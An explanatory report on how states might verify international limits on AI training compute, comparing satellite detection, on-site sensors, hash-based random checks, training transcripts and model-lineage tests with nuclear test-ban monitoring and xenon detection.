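A seismometer in one country can record an explosion in another because seismic waves travel through the ground. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad. Satellites can photograph a data centre, its power lines and the heat it gives off, but they cannot show what its computers are calculating.

A monitor must find out whether a facility exists, whether it is running, and what it is computing. Outside observers can find many large facilities and can sometimes tell whether they are running, but they can rarely learn what the chips are computing without a spy. Nuclear plants posed the same problem. A US official explained in 1967 that foreign governments could often locate a plant by themselves but usually needed inspectors to learn what went on inside (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

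### Finding data centres from public sources

Epoch AI maps large AI data centres using only public or commercially available information. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and building permits, which may narrow a site's location to a town or county. They then search satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

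The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its dimensions and its fans, then calculates

power for computing = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their total capacity is 210.5 megawatts according to the model, and about 212 megawatts based on the water flow stated in a permit. Such close agreement is unusual, but Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

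The method can fail when the cooling equipment is unfamiliar or hidden. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered to customers. By 4 August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. By December, it included roughly 46 percent of the world's operating AI capacity.

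This is a remarkable result for public research, but it does not measure the chance of finding a secret site, because a government hiding a data centre would not publish permits or announce the project. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of computing power.

Satellite images are most useful once observers know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. The developer said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although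 the company had permission for 15. A satellite image from October shows 12.

The location was public in both cases. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations aren't already known, because even very large ones can look like other industrial buildings.

### The 10-megawatt figure

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. This estimate rests on one test of a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10, and the real threshold for detection could be well below 10.

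A boundary somewhere in this range makes physical sense, because smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| Capacity | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
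| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 H100-equivalents | Small packaged units | 43 percent of commercial buildings have similar ones |

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. With Parshall's allowance for cooling, 10 megawatts would supply only 6,250 chips. A site with 10,000 chips could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 100 would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

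The figure is much weaker than a seismic detection threshold. It has no stated probability or region, and it applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers, but their abilities are secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buried data centres with the methods these agencies already have for finding underground construction.

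A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would flag about 5,900 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings. Analysts could dismiss some of these after a closer look, but they might need someone to visit the rest.

### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building may be empty, or its chips may be waiting for electricity. Moving fans are one sign of activity. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges one building in Virginia to be operating because the fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in a satellite image. The streaks appear because some satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each colour.

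Heat is another sign. A data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips and cooling never stop. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company says such images can show industrial activity by day and night, and a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing thermal images on data centres.

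Neither sign shows how heavily the chips are being used. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images don't reveal how fast the fans are turning, so analysts can estimate a site's capacity but not its use. A building that stays hot may also contain cryptocurrency mining machines instead of AI chips. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, the largest of them around 500 megawatts.

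### What the chips are computing

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a site without knowing what its chips are used for. It estimates the site's computing power at 199,000 H100-equivalents, names four types of Google chip and projects the site's growth to 2028, but it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". AI companies often rent computing power from others, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. An observer who doesn't know who is using the chips is even less likely to know whether the work is training, or how many FLOP it has used.

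*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) concludes that states can't reliably learn the details of one another's computations without the host's cooperation, so monitoring from outside is of limited use for enforcing rules about them. Espionage is the main exception, since a spy or a hacked computer might reveal a secret training run directly. But nobody can calculate the probability that a spy will be in the right place, as seismologists can calculate the probability that a network of stations will detect an explosion.

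### What each method needs from the host

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues, proposes six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips for months. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three layers rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer is meant to give largely independent evidence, so that a state which defeats one must still defeat the others.

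Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less robust. Of the six, only intelligence work is designed to operate without the host's agreement, though a whistleblower might also contact a foreign government secretly.

The table adds some methods from outside the six layers and shows how much access each one needs.

| Method | What the host has to provide | What the monitor can learn |
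| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Nothing | Location and size of large sites, sometimes whether they are running |
| Espionage | Nothing | Potentially anything, but unpredictably |
| Permits and company statements | Public records | Location, size and plans |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly | Finer detail of the outside |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who can speak safely | Whatever the staff know and will reveal |
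| Grid data | Honest records from utilities | Unusual electrical loads |
| On-site inspectors | Entry to the building | Which chips are there and whether monitoring equipment is intact |
| Power sensors | Entry to install and check them | Roughly what kind of work the chips do |
| Network taps | Access to the cables | Which work the chips did |
| Chip security features | Chips that both sides trust | Which work the chips did |
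| Re-running declared work | The code and data, in a secure computer | Whether the declaration was true |

The methods that reveal the most about a computation are in the lower part of the table, and they all need close access. For example, the current probe that Kimpson used to detect undeclared training works only if someone clamps it around the cables that power the chip.

Re-running declared work needs to be combined with another method, because an operator might honestly declare a lawful job, which the monitor could repeat and confirm, while running a secret one on other chips. Baker and colleagues therefore want the monitor to add up the computing that the declared jobs need and compare it with the site's total, as estimated from sensors. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the estimated total for a month is 7 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 6.3 million, the operator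 has to explain the remaining 700,000, which is enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. But estimates from power sensors can be off by much more than this 10 percent, so small secret jobs could go unnoticed.

### When the host refuses

Test-ban monitoring also depends on hosts to some extent. Governments host the stations and could in principle cut off the data. On-site inspections need the inspected country's consent, which the treaty would require states to give once it is in force.

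But a country can't shut down monitoring stations outside its borders. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, uses the test-ban network as an example of monitoring that works without the observed state's agreement. When the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test in 2020, the recorded signals came from a station in Kazakhstan. Losing nearby stations would still make small explosions harder to detect, because at least three stations have to record an event. By contrast, if a data centre disconnects its power sensors and network taps, the monitor has no measurements of its computing.

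Refusing access could itself count as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest writing this into an agreement, and nuclear inspectors already treat a lack of cooperation as a possible sign of cheating. Under such a rule, a country could not escape punishment simply by refusing access, though other governments would still have to guess why it had refused.

Iraq shows how badly that guess can go wrong. During the 1990s it blocked inspections of presidential palaces and of the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's security, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq mainly feared inspections would help the United States overthrow Saddam. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams and was supporting his opponents. Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, but its refusal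 to prove this contributed to the 2003 war.

### The cost of transparency

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to illustrate a general problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but the same monitoring may expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the watched state will keep to an agreement without inspections only if

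[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward for compliance that the cheating state would lose. The bracketed term is the total chance that cheating is discovered, because in the model a successful effort becomes obvious.

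Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5, so τ has to be at least 44 percent. If satellites and spies give a τ of only 20 percent, the state will cheat. Inspections might raise τ to 60 percent, which would be enough to deter cheating. But what the inspectors learn must also not make it worthwhile for their own government to break the deal and attack. No agreement will work if every level of access that would deter cheating would also make such an attack worthwhile.

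Two cases from between the world wars fit this pattern. The great powers limited battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would expose what one of its ministers called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how poorly prepared its forces were.

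Like a battleship, a large data centre takes a year or more to build and is hard to hide, so other states could probably verify a limit on how many a country has. A limit on what a data centre is used for is more like a limit on aircraft factories, because the same equipment can switch quickly between lawful and forbidden work.

Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964, to better spy satellites. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy mainly because the trade-off between transparency and security rules out the inspections they demand. That is difficult to prove from a few cases, but the test-ban network's strength is consistent with their theory,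 since a seismometer abroad can detect a test without giving anyone access to a weapons laboratory.

### Why AI may be especially hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. One factor is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, because inspectors need more access when the two look alike. Another is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets that access exposes.

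| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states limit inspections or rely on intelligence |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept close inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones: the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail |

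Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies and found that this scheme explains much of the record. Nuclear power is a useful contrast with AI. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart. But inspectors there learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries, which helps explain why governments let them in.

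They place AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and the same systems could end up in many weapons and products. They suggest restricting how states use AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

This prediction is too strong for a limit on training compute. Coe and Vaynman's argument concerns military AI, where inspectors would have to work out what a system is for. They wouldn't have to do that under a limit that applies equally to civilian and military training, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP breaks it regardless of its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea for the 1930s, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on armies easier to check. That would have disrupted civilian life enormously,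 and a strict limit on training would also mean giving up useful products.

A compute limit doesn't solve the problem of integration, however, because one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley therefore places AI computing between missile silos, which satellites can easily count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

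### Daley's feedback loop

Access to a data centre could reveal much more than whether a training run stayed below a limit. According to Daley, it could show how quickly a country could gather its computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even summary reports could show how often the laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store these reports and analyse them later with better AI.

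Daley thinks these risks are self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves other governments unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better analysis of the data doesn't necessarily help, because it reveals more secrets as well as more violations.

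In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical calculation.

The loop isn't inevitable, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites couldn't reliably count them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew this would miss some violations but judged it good enough.

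Attitudes can also change while the technology stays the same. Soviet leaders came to believe that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leadership can make rivals more open to agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

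### Checking a computation without revealing it

Designers of confidential verification for AI want equipment that, like that factory sensor, confirms compliance and discloses almost nothing else. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and checking secret data in a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. They assume that distributed training works well, that methods improve fast, and that rules may have to cover even secret military computing.

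A detailed version comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The system would work as follows:

1. Taps on the data centre's network record the data passing through the cables.
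2. The taps send the other country only signed hashes of these records, while the operator keeps the records themselves.
3. The other country later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching records into a guarded computer with no outside connection. This computer checks them against the hashes and repeats the work.
5. The computer releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work was training or inference.

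Random checks can be effective because a secret violator has to escape every one of them. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one job in 10,000 does, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even 30,000 checks is realistic.

Random checks only work if the records are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. An operator might still train a model secretly inside, but would find it very hard to send the weights out unnoticed. A special gateway would remove subtler channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of signals. Someone could also carry a disk out of the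 building, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves.

These designs answer part of Daley's objection. They greatly reduce what a monitor learns about the computing, and the inspected country doesn't have to trust chips that its rival made. But the rival still needs guards, inspectors and sensors at the site. Vaynman points out that some disclosure is unavoidable, because a monitoring agreement that reveals the location of a military base also gives the other side a target. This matters more for small military data centres than for giant commercial ones, which satellites have already photographed.

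Confidential verification also can't find unknown sites. If a government trains a model in a building that nobody has declared or found, there are no taps on its cables. Remote detection and confidential checks therefore depend on each other, and together they are weakest against hidden sites too small for satellites to detect.

Technical faults can also look like cheating. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software had an error. Cankaya wants both countries to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with the operator disclosing more at each stage. That could restart Daley's loop, since a false alarm would give the other country a reason to demand more access.

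### How much of this exists

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This is an expert forecast, and most of the necessary equipment has not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

| Tool | Stage of development |
| --- | --- |
| Power sensors | Researchers have tested them on single chips |
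| Taps on all outside connections | A 2026 design, with an estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months |
| Complete system of taps and random checks | A working draft that asks experts to find its flaws |
| Chip security features | Already in some AI chips, but not yet able to verify a run across many of them |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the relevant chip security technology covered only work on a single chip, though Nvidia had indicated that a future generation would support more. This limit is serious because a large training run uses thousands of chips.

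Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation. Their success depends on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal those people are.

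## What a nuclear test and a finished training run leave behind

Seismic waves from a small underground explosion don't show whether it was nuclear, but radioactive gas can, and it sometimes reaches the surface weeks later. A finished training run also leaves plenty of evidence, but most of it is data that the operator stores and can delete.

### Xenon from underground

When uranium or plutonium atoms split, some of the fragments are radioactive forms (isotopes) of xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to contain. Some may escape through cracks soon after the explosion, and more can seep out over weeks or months as changes in air pressure draw gas from the ground. The National Research Council considers it theoretically possible to detect seepage more than 300 days after a test.

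The treaty calls for xenon equipment at 40 of its 80 radionuclide stations. Each of these stations draws in air, separates out the xenon and measures its radiation. The four useful isotopes have very different half-lives, the time in which half of an isotope's atoms decay. An m in an isotope's name, as in xenon-133m, marks a nucleus with extra energy.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
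| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours | Practically none | Practically none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 1 percent | Practically none |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 15 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 44 percent | 4 percent |

A sample that contains two isotopes can be used as a clock. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so the ratio of the first to the second falls with time:

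ratio after t days = starting ratio × 2^(−t/9.2)

The ratio halves about every nine days. Analysts who know what ratio an explosion produces can calculate its date from the measured ratio. The full calculation is harder, because radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon for weeks.

Ratios also help rule out nuclear reactors. In a reactor that runs for months, the short-lived isotopes decay almost as fast as they form, while xenon-131m has time to build up. An explosion produces all the isotopes at once, so its gas starts with relatively more of the short-lived ones. Plants that make medical isotopes are harder to rule out, because they irradiate uranium for only a few days, so their gas looks more like a bomb's. The treaty's analysts rank detections from 1 to 5, and a few each year reach level 5 because of sources such as these plants.

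Detection also depends on how much xenon leaks and where the wind carries it. If a tenth of the xenon from a one-kiloton underground test escapes promptly, the planned network has, on average, about an 88 percent chance of detecting it within 14 days. Xenon equipment at all 80 stations would raise that to about 97 percent. But less than a tenth may escape. The National Research Council estimates that prompt leaks might be detectable off site in at least half of tests of around a kiloton or more.

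### The North Korean tests

North Korea's six declared tests show how irregular this evidence is.

| Test | Xenon detected | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2006 | Xenon-133 at Yellowknife, Canada | About two weeks |
| May 2009 | None | |
| February 2013 | Xenon-133 and xenon-131m at Takasaki, Japan, with lower levels at Ussuriysk, Russia | 55 days |
| January 2016 | Radioactive xenon in Japan, of uncertain origin | Seven weeks |
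| September 2016 | No clear detection | |
| September 2017 | No clear detection | |

The gas detected in 2006 had travelled more than 7,500 kilometres, according to The Wire Science. Analysts had only one isotope, so they couldn't date the gas by a ratio of isotopes and had to rely on wind models.

The 2013 case is stronger. *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*, from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA), reports no significant detection in the first three weeks. Both isotopes then appeared together at Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site. CTBTO (2013) announced that their ratio was consistent with the nuclear test. The ratio pointed to fission more than 50 days earlier, but a reactor could also have produced it, and CTBTO was still ruling out other sources, as the UN reported at the time. The case for a test rests on the ratio fitting the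 date seismologists already had, together with weather models showing that the air could have come from the place they had identified.

Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, concluded that the xenon from North Korea's test must have escaped in more than one release. Each release contained about 1 to 10 percent of the xenon that a 10-kiloton explosion would make, or 10 to 100 percent of the xenon from a one-kiloton explosion. Analysts can therefore learn little about the yield from the amount of gas unless they know what share leaked. They also couldn't tell from the isotopes what fissile material North Korea had used.

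North Korea's 2009 nuclear test was larger than its 2006 test, yet no station found xenon from it. In Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon*, Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, suggested that the gas was contained partly by deliberate concealment and partly by accident, since melting and collapse after an explosion can seal it in. CTBTO officials called this an educated guess and said they might never know without an inspection.

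In May 2010, radionuclide stations picked up hints of a nuclear explosion, but there was no generally accepted seismic event to match. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* calls the case "not proven" and argues that an on-site inspection could have settled it. So the absence of xenon doesn't rule out a nuclear test, and xenon without a matching seismic event may not be enough to prove one. But when xenon is detected, it can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone can't.

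### What remains after training

A training run leaves several kinds of evidence, and none of them drifts across a border by itself.

| What remains | Does it leave the site unaided? | Does it show how much computation the run used? | How long does it last? | Can the host destroy or forge it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | No, though one person can carry a copy | No, only the size of the model | Indefinitely | Easy to delete if there are no other copies, and further training alters them |
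| Checkpoints, logs and training data | No | Yes, if they are complete and genuine | As long as the host keeps them | Both |
| Power and purchase records | Partly, because suppliers keep copies | Only a rough upper limit | Often for years | Hard for a company, easier for a state |
| Staff who know | Only if somebody talks | Roughly, if they worked on the run | For years, though memories fade | The host can intimidate them, and they can lie |
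| The model's behaviour | Only if outsiders can use the model or see its work | Weakly | While the model is in use | The host can restrict access or make the model seem weaker |

The weights that a training run produces take up little space. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Shavit (2023) warns in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can copy a model's weights undetectably and then run the model on consumer chips. An inspector who finds the weights has good evidence that somebody trained a model, because random weights can't solve hard problems. But the file may not show who trained the model, when, or with how many FLOP.

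Only the checkpoints, logs and data describe the training run itself, and the host controls all of them. Power bills and chip invoices are harder for a company to falsify, because the utility and the supplier have their own copies, but they show only what the company could have computed.

### Training transcripts

Shavit proposed a way to make such records trustworthy enough for a treaty. The proposal centers on a training transcript, which contains a run's settings, its training data in order, and the checkpoints saved along the way. Since an operator could invent a transcript, the chips would also have to produce a record. At random moments, built-in software on each chip would copy the part of the model in its memory and calculate a hash of the copy. The operator would keep the copy, and the hash would stay on the chip or go to a trusted server.

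An inspection would then work like this:

1. The inspector reads a hash from a chip.
2. The operator supplies the matching piece of the model and the transcript of the run that produced it.
3. Inside a computer that both sides trust, the inspector chooses a few stretches between checkpoints and repeats the training in them.
4. If the repeated training ends close enough to the recorded checkpoints, the inspector accepts those stretches.
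5. The inspector checks the run described in the transcript against the treaty's limits.

For the fourth step, "close enough" means

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the recomputed set, the bars stand for the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. Some tolerance is normally necessary because the same training gives slightly different results on different hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found such differences among three types of chip, even with the same software version and random seed.

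Shavit took the idea of repeating selected stretches of training from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which aimed to let developers prove that a model was theirs. In an ownership dispute, a thief wants to claim a model without paying to train it, so a fake transcript that costs as much as honest training is no threat. A treaty violator may be willing to pay more than that, and also has the true transcript to work from. Shavit therefore treats a secure method as an unsolved problem and suggests partial defences. Developers could be required to commit to their data and settings before training, and to start every run from random weights generated in a known way, so that they can't report one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

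### Weaknesses and repairs

The original proof-of-learning method was weaker than its designers had hoped. Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a cheaper test based on memory. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measured this as

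memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the training text

In a genuine transcript, memorisation of each batch of data should jump at the next checkpoint, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't show. Checking 1 percent of the data in each stretch takes about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. The method also derives the order of the data from a hash of the data, to stop a developer from constructing data to fit a desired result.

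For a compute limit, the main concern is undeclared extra training. The memory test can't catch it, because the inspector doesn't know what extra text to test for. Repeating the affected stretch of training can, but the inspector has to choose the right stretch. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, this method revealed even 5 percent of added text from a different source, though they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches could escape detection. Their main experiments used a model with 124 million weights and about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of what the draft agreement on superintelligence would allow.

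Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether statistics from a training run could replace repeating any of it, and found that they could not. None of the statistical detectors in the study rated a fabricated record that reused genuine statistics as more suspicious than an honest one. Repeating randomly chosen stretches of the run exposed the fabrications. If a tenth of the record is fabricated, 30 random checks have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false stretch. The complete system wrongly rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs. The models were tiny, with at most 500,000 weights.

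Checking suspicious stretches of training instead of random ones can save work, but whether it does depends on the violation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, studied fine-tuning, a short later stage of training that adapts an existing model. If five of 200 steps are false, ten random checks have only a 23 percent chance of hitting one. The researchers directed more checks to steps with unusual records and made enough checks to have at least a 90 percent chance of a hit. For two kinds of altered training settings, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent compared with random checking. In a case where the skipped updates didn't look unusual, the audit took 38 percent longer. To calculate how many checks to make, the researchers used their knowledge of where the violations were, which a real inspector wouldn't have.

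The tolerance itself may be avoidable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model with a billion weights whose developers made every training step repeatable to the last bit on several kinds of ordinary hardware. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An inspector can therefore demand an exact match, with no margin of error for a fake to exploit. However, the main calculations ran several times slower than usual. The developers also used roughly a tenth of the training text of a comparable model, which implies a training run of only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

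Cryptography could in principle prove that a developer trained a model as declared without revealing the data or weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider this impractical for large language models. One earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a much simpler network, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. They instead prove how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model took 131 seconds. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it doesn't show how many FLOP the training used.

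These repairs make a cooperative developer's transcripts much more credible. None has yet worked on a run anywhere near a treaty threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists proof of training among the methods that need research. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to cover because the model generates its own training text during the run, so the developer can't commit to that text in advance. Even a perfect transcript of one run can't show whether there was a second run on other chips. Shavit's hashes are meant to detect such a run, but only on chips that have the necessary software and are open to inspection.

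### Tracing one model to another

If a model is found without a transcript, its answers may still show where it came from. A developer might say that a powerful model is only a modified version of a freely downloadable one, and modifying a model would take little new training. Lineage tests can check whether one model came from the other by comparing the two.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) evaluated an existing test of this kind on 176 language models. The test detected 146 of 160 pairs in which one model came from the other, and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Suppose 100 developers say they adapted a public model, and five of them actually trained a new one. At these rates, the test would fail to confirm about eight of the 95 honest claims and the five false ones, leaving inspectors with a manageable 13 developers to question. The test would be less useful for a blind search,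 because comparing a thousand unknown models with a thousand possible ancestors makes a million pairs and could produce about 400 false matches, though a rate based on one error is very uncertain.

Other tests control the error more formally. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a short list of likely related models instead of a yes or no for each pair. When two of 50 candidates were related to the tested model, the list included both in 96 percent of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

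*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether another model descends from it. That order leaves slight traces in a model's behaviour. If developers shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model would match the order only by chance, and analysts can calculate how often that would happen. The test can sometimes work using only text that the suspect model has written. An inspector who holds a genuine transcript of a training run could use the test to check whether a model found elsewhere descends from that run.

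All these methods need a known model to compare the suspect model with. *Stemma* (2026), for example, needs the probabilities that the known model assigns to possible next words, and it assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. A secret model trained from scratch has no known ancestor. A very capable model that matches nothing on record is a reason to suspect an undeclared run, but the test may also have missed a match.

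### Estimating the computation from the model

An inspector with the weights can count them, but the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token also requires the number of training tokens. The weights don't reveal that number, and developers choose very different amounts of text. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists three models with 8 billion weights each:

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
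| --- | --- | --- |
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The largest training compute total is 35 times the smallest. Qwen3-8B would be illegal under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the other two models would not, although all three files are about the same size.

Reinforcement learning adds computation that is even harder to reconstruct. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the computation used to generate each token, train on it and, in some set-ups, check it with a reference model. The total depends on how many tokens the model generated during training, which the weights don't record. Even developers' own figures are hard to compare. *Limite 1B* (2026) leaves reinforcement learning out of its estimate and warns that the figures for other models don't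 all include the same training stages.

A model's ability is no better a guide to how much computation was used to train it. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares small models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent. One version of Gamayun scored 29.0 percent. Another version, whose training data included instructions, scored 43.9 percent with the same estimated 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. A Llama model trained with 2.5 times as much computation scored only 31.2 percent before instruction training and 45.6 percent after it. An inspector who estimated FLOP from these scores could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, even if no one was trying to deceive them.

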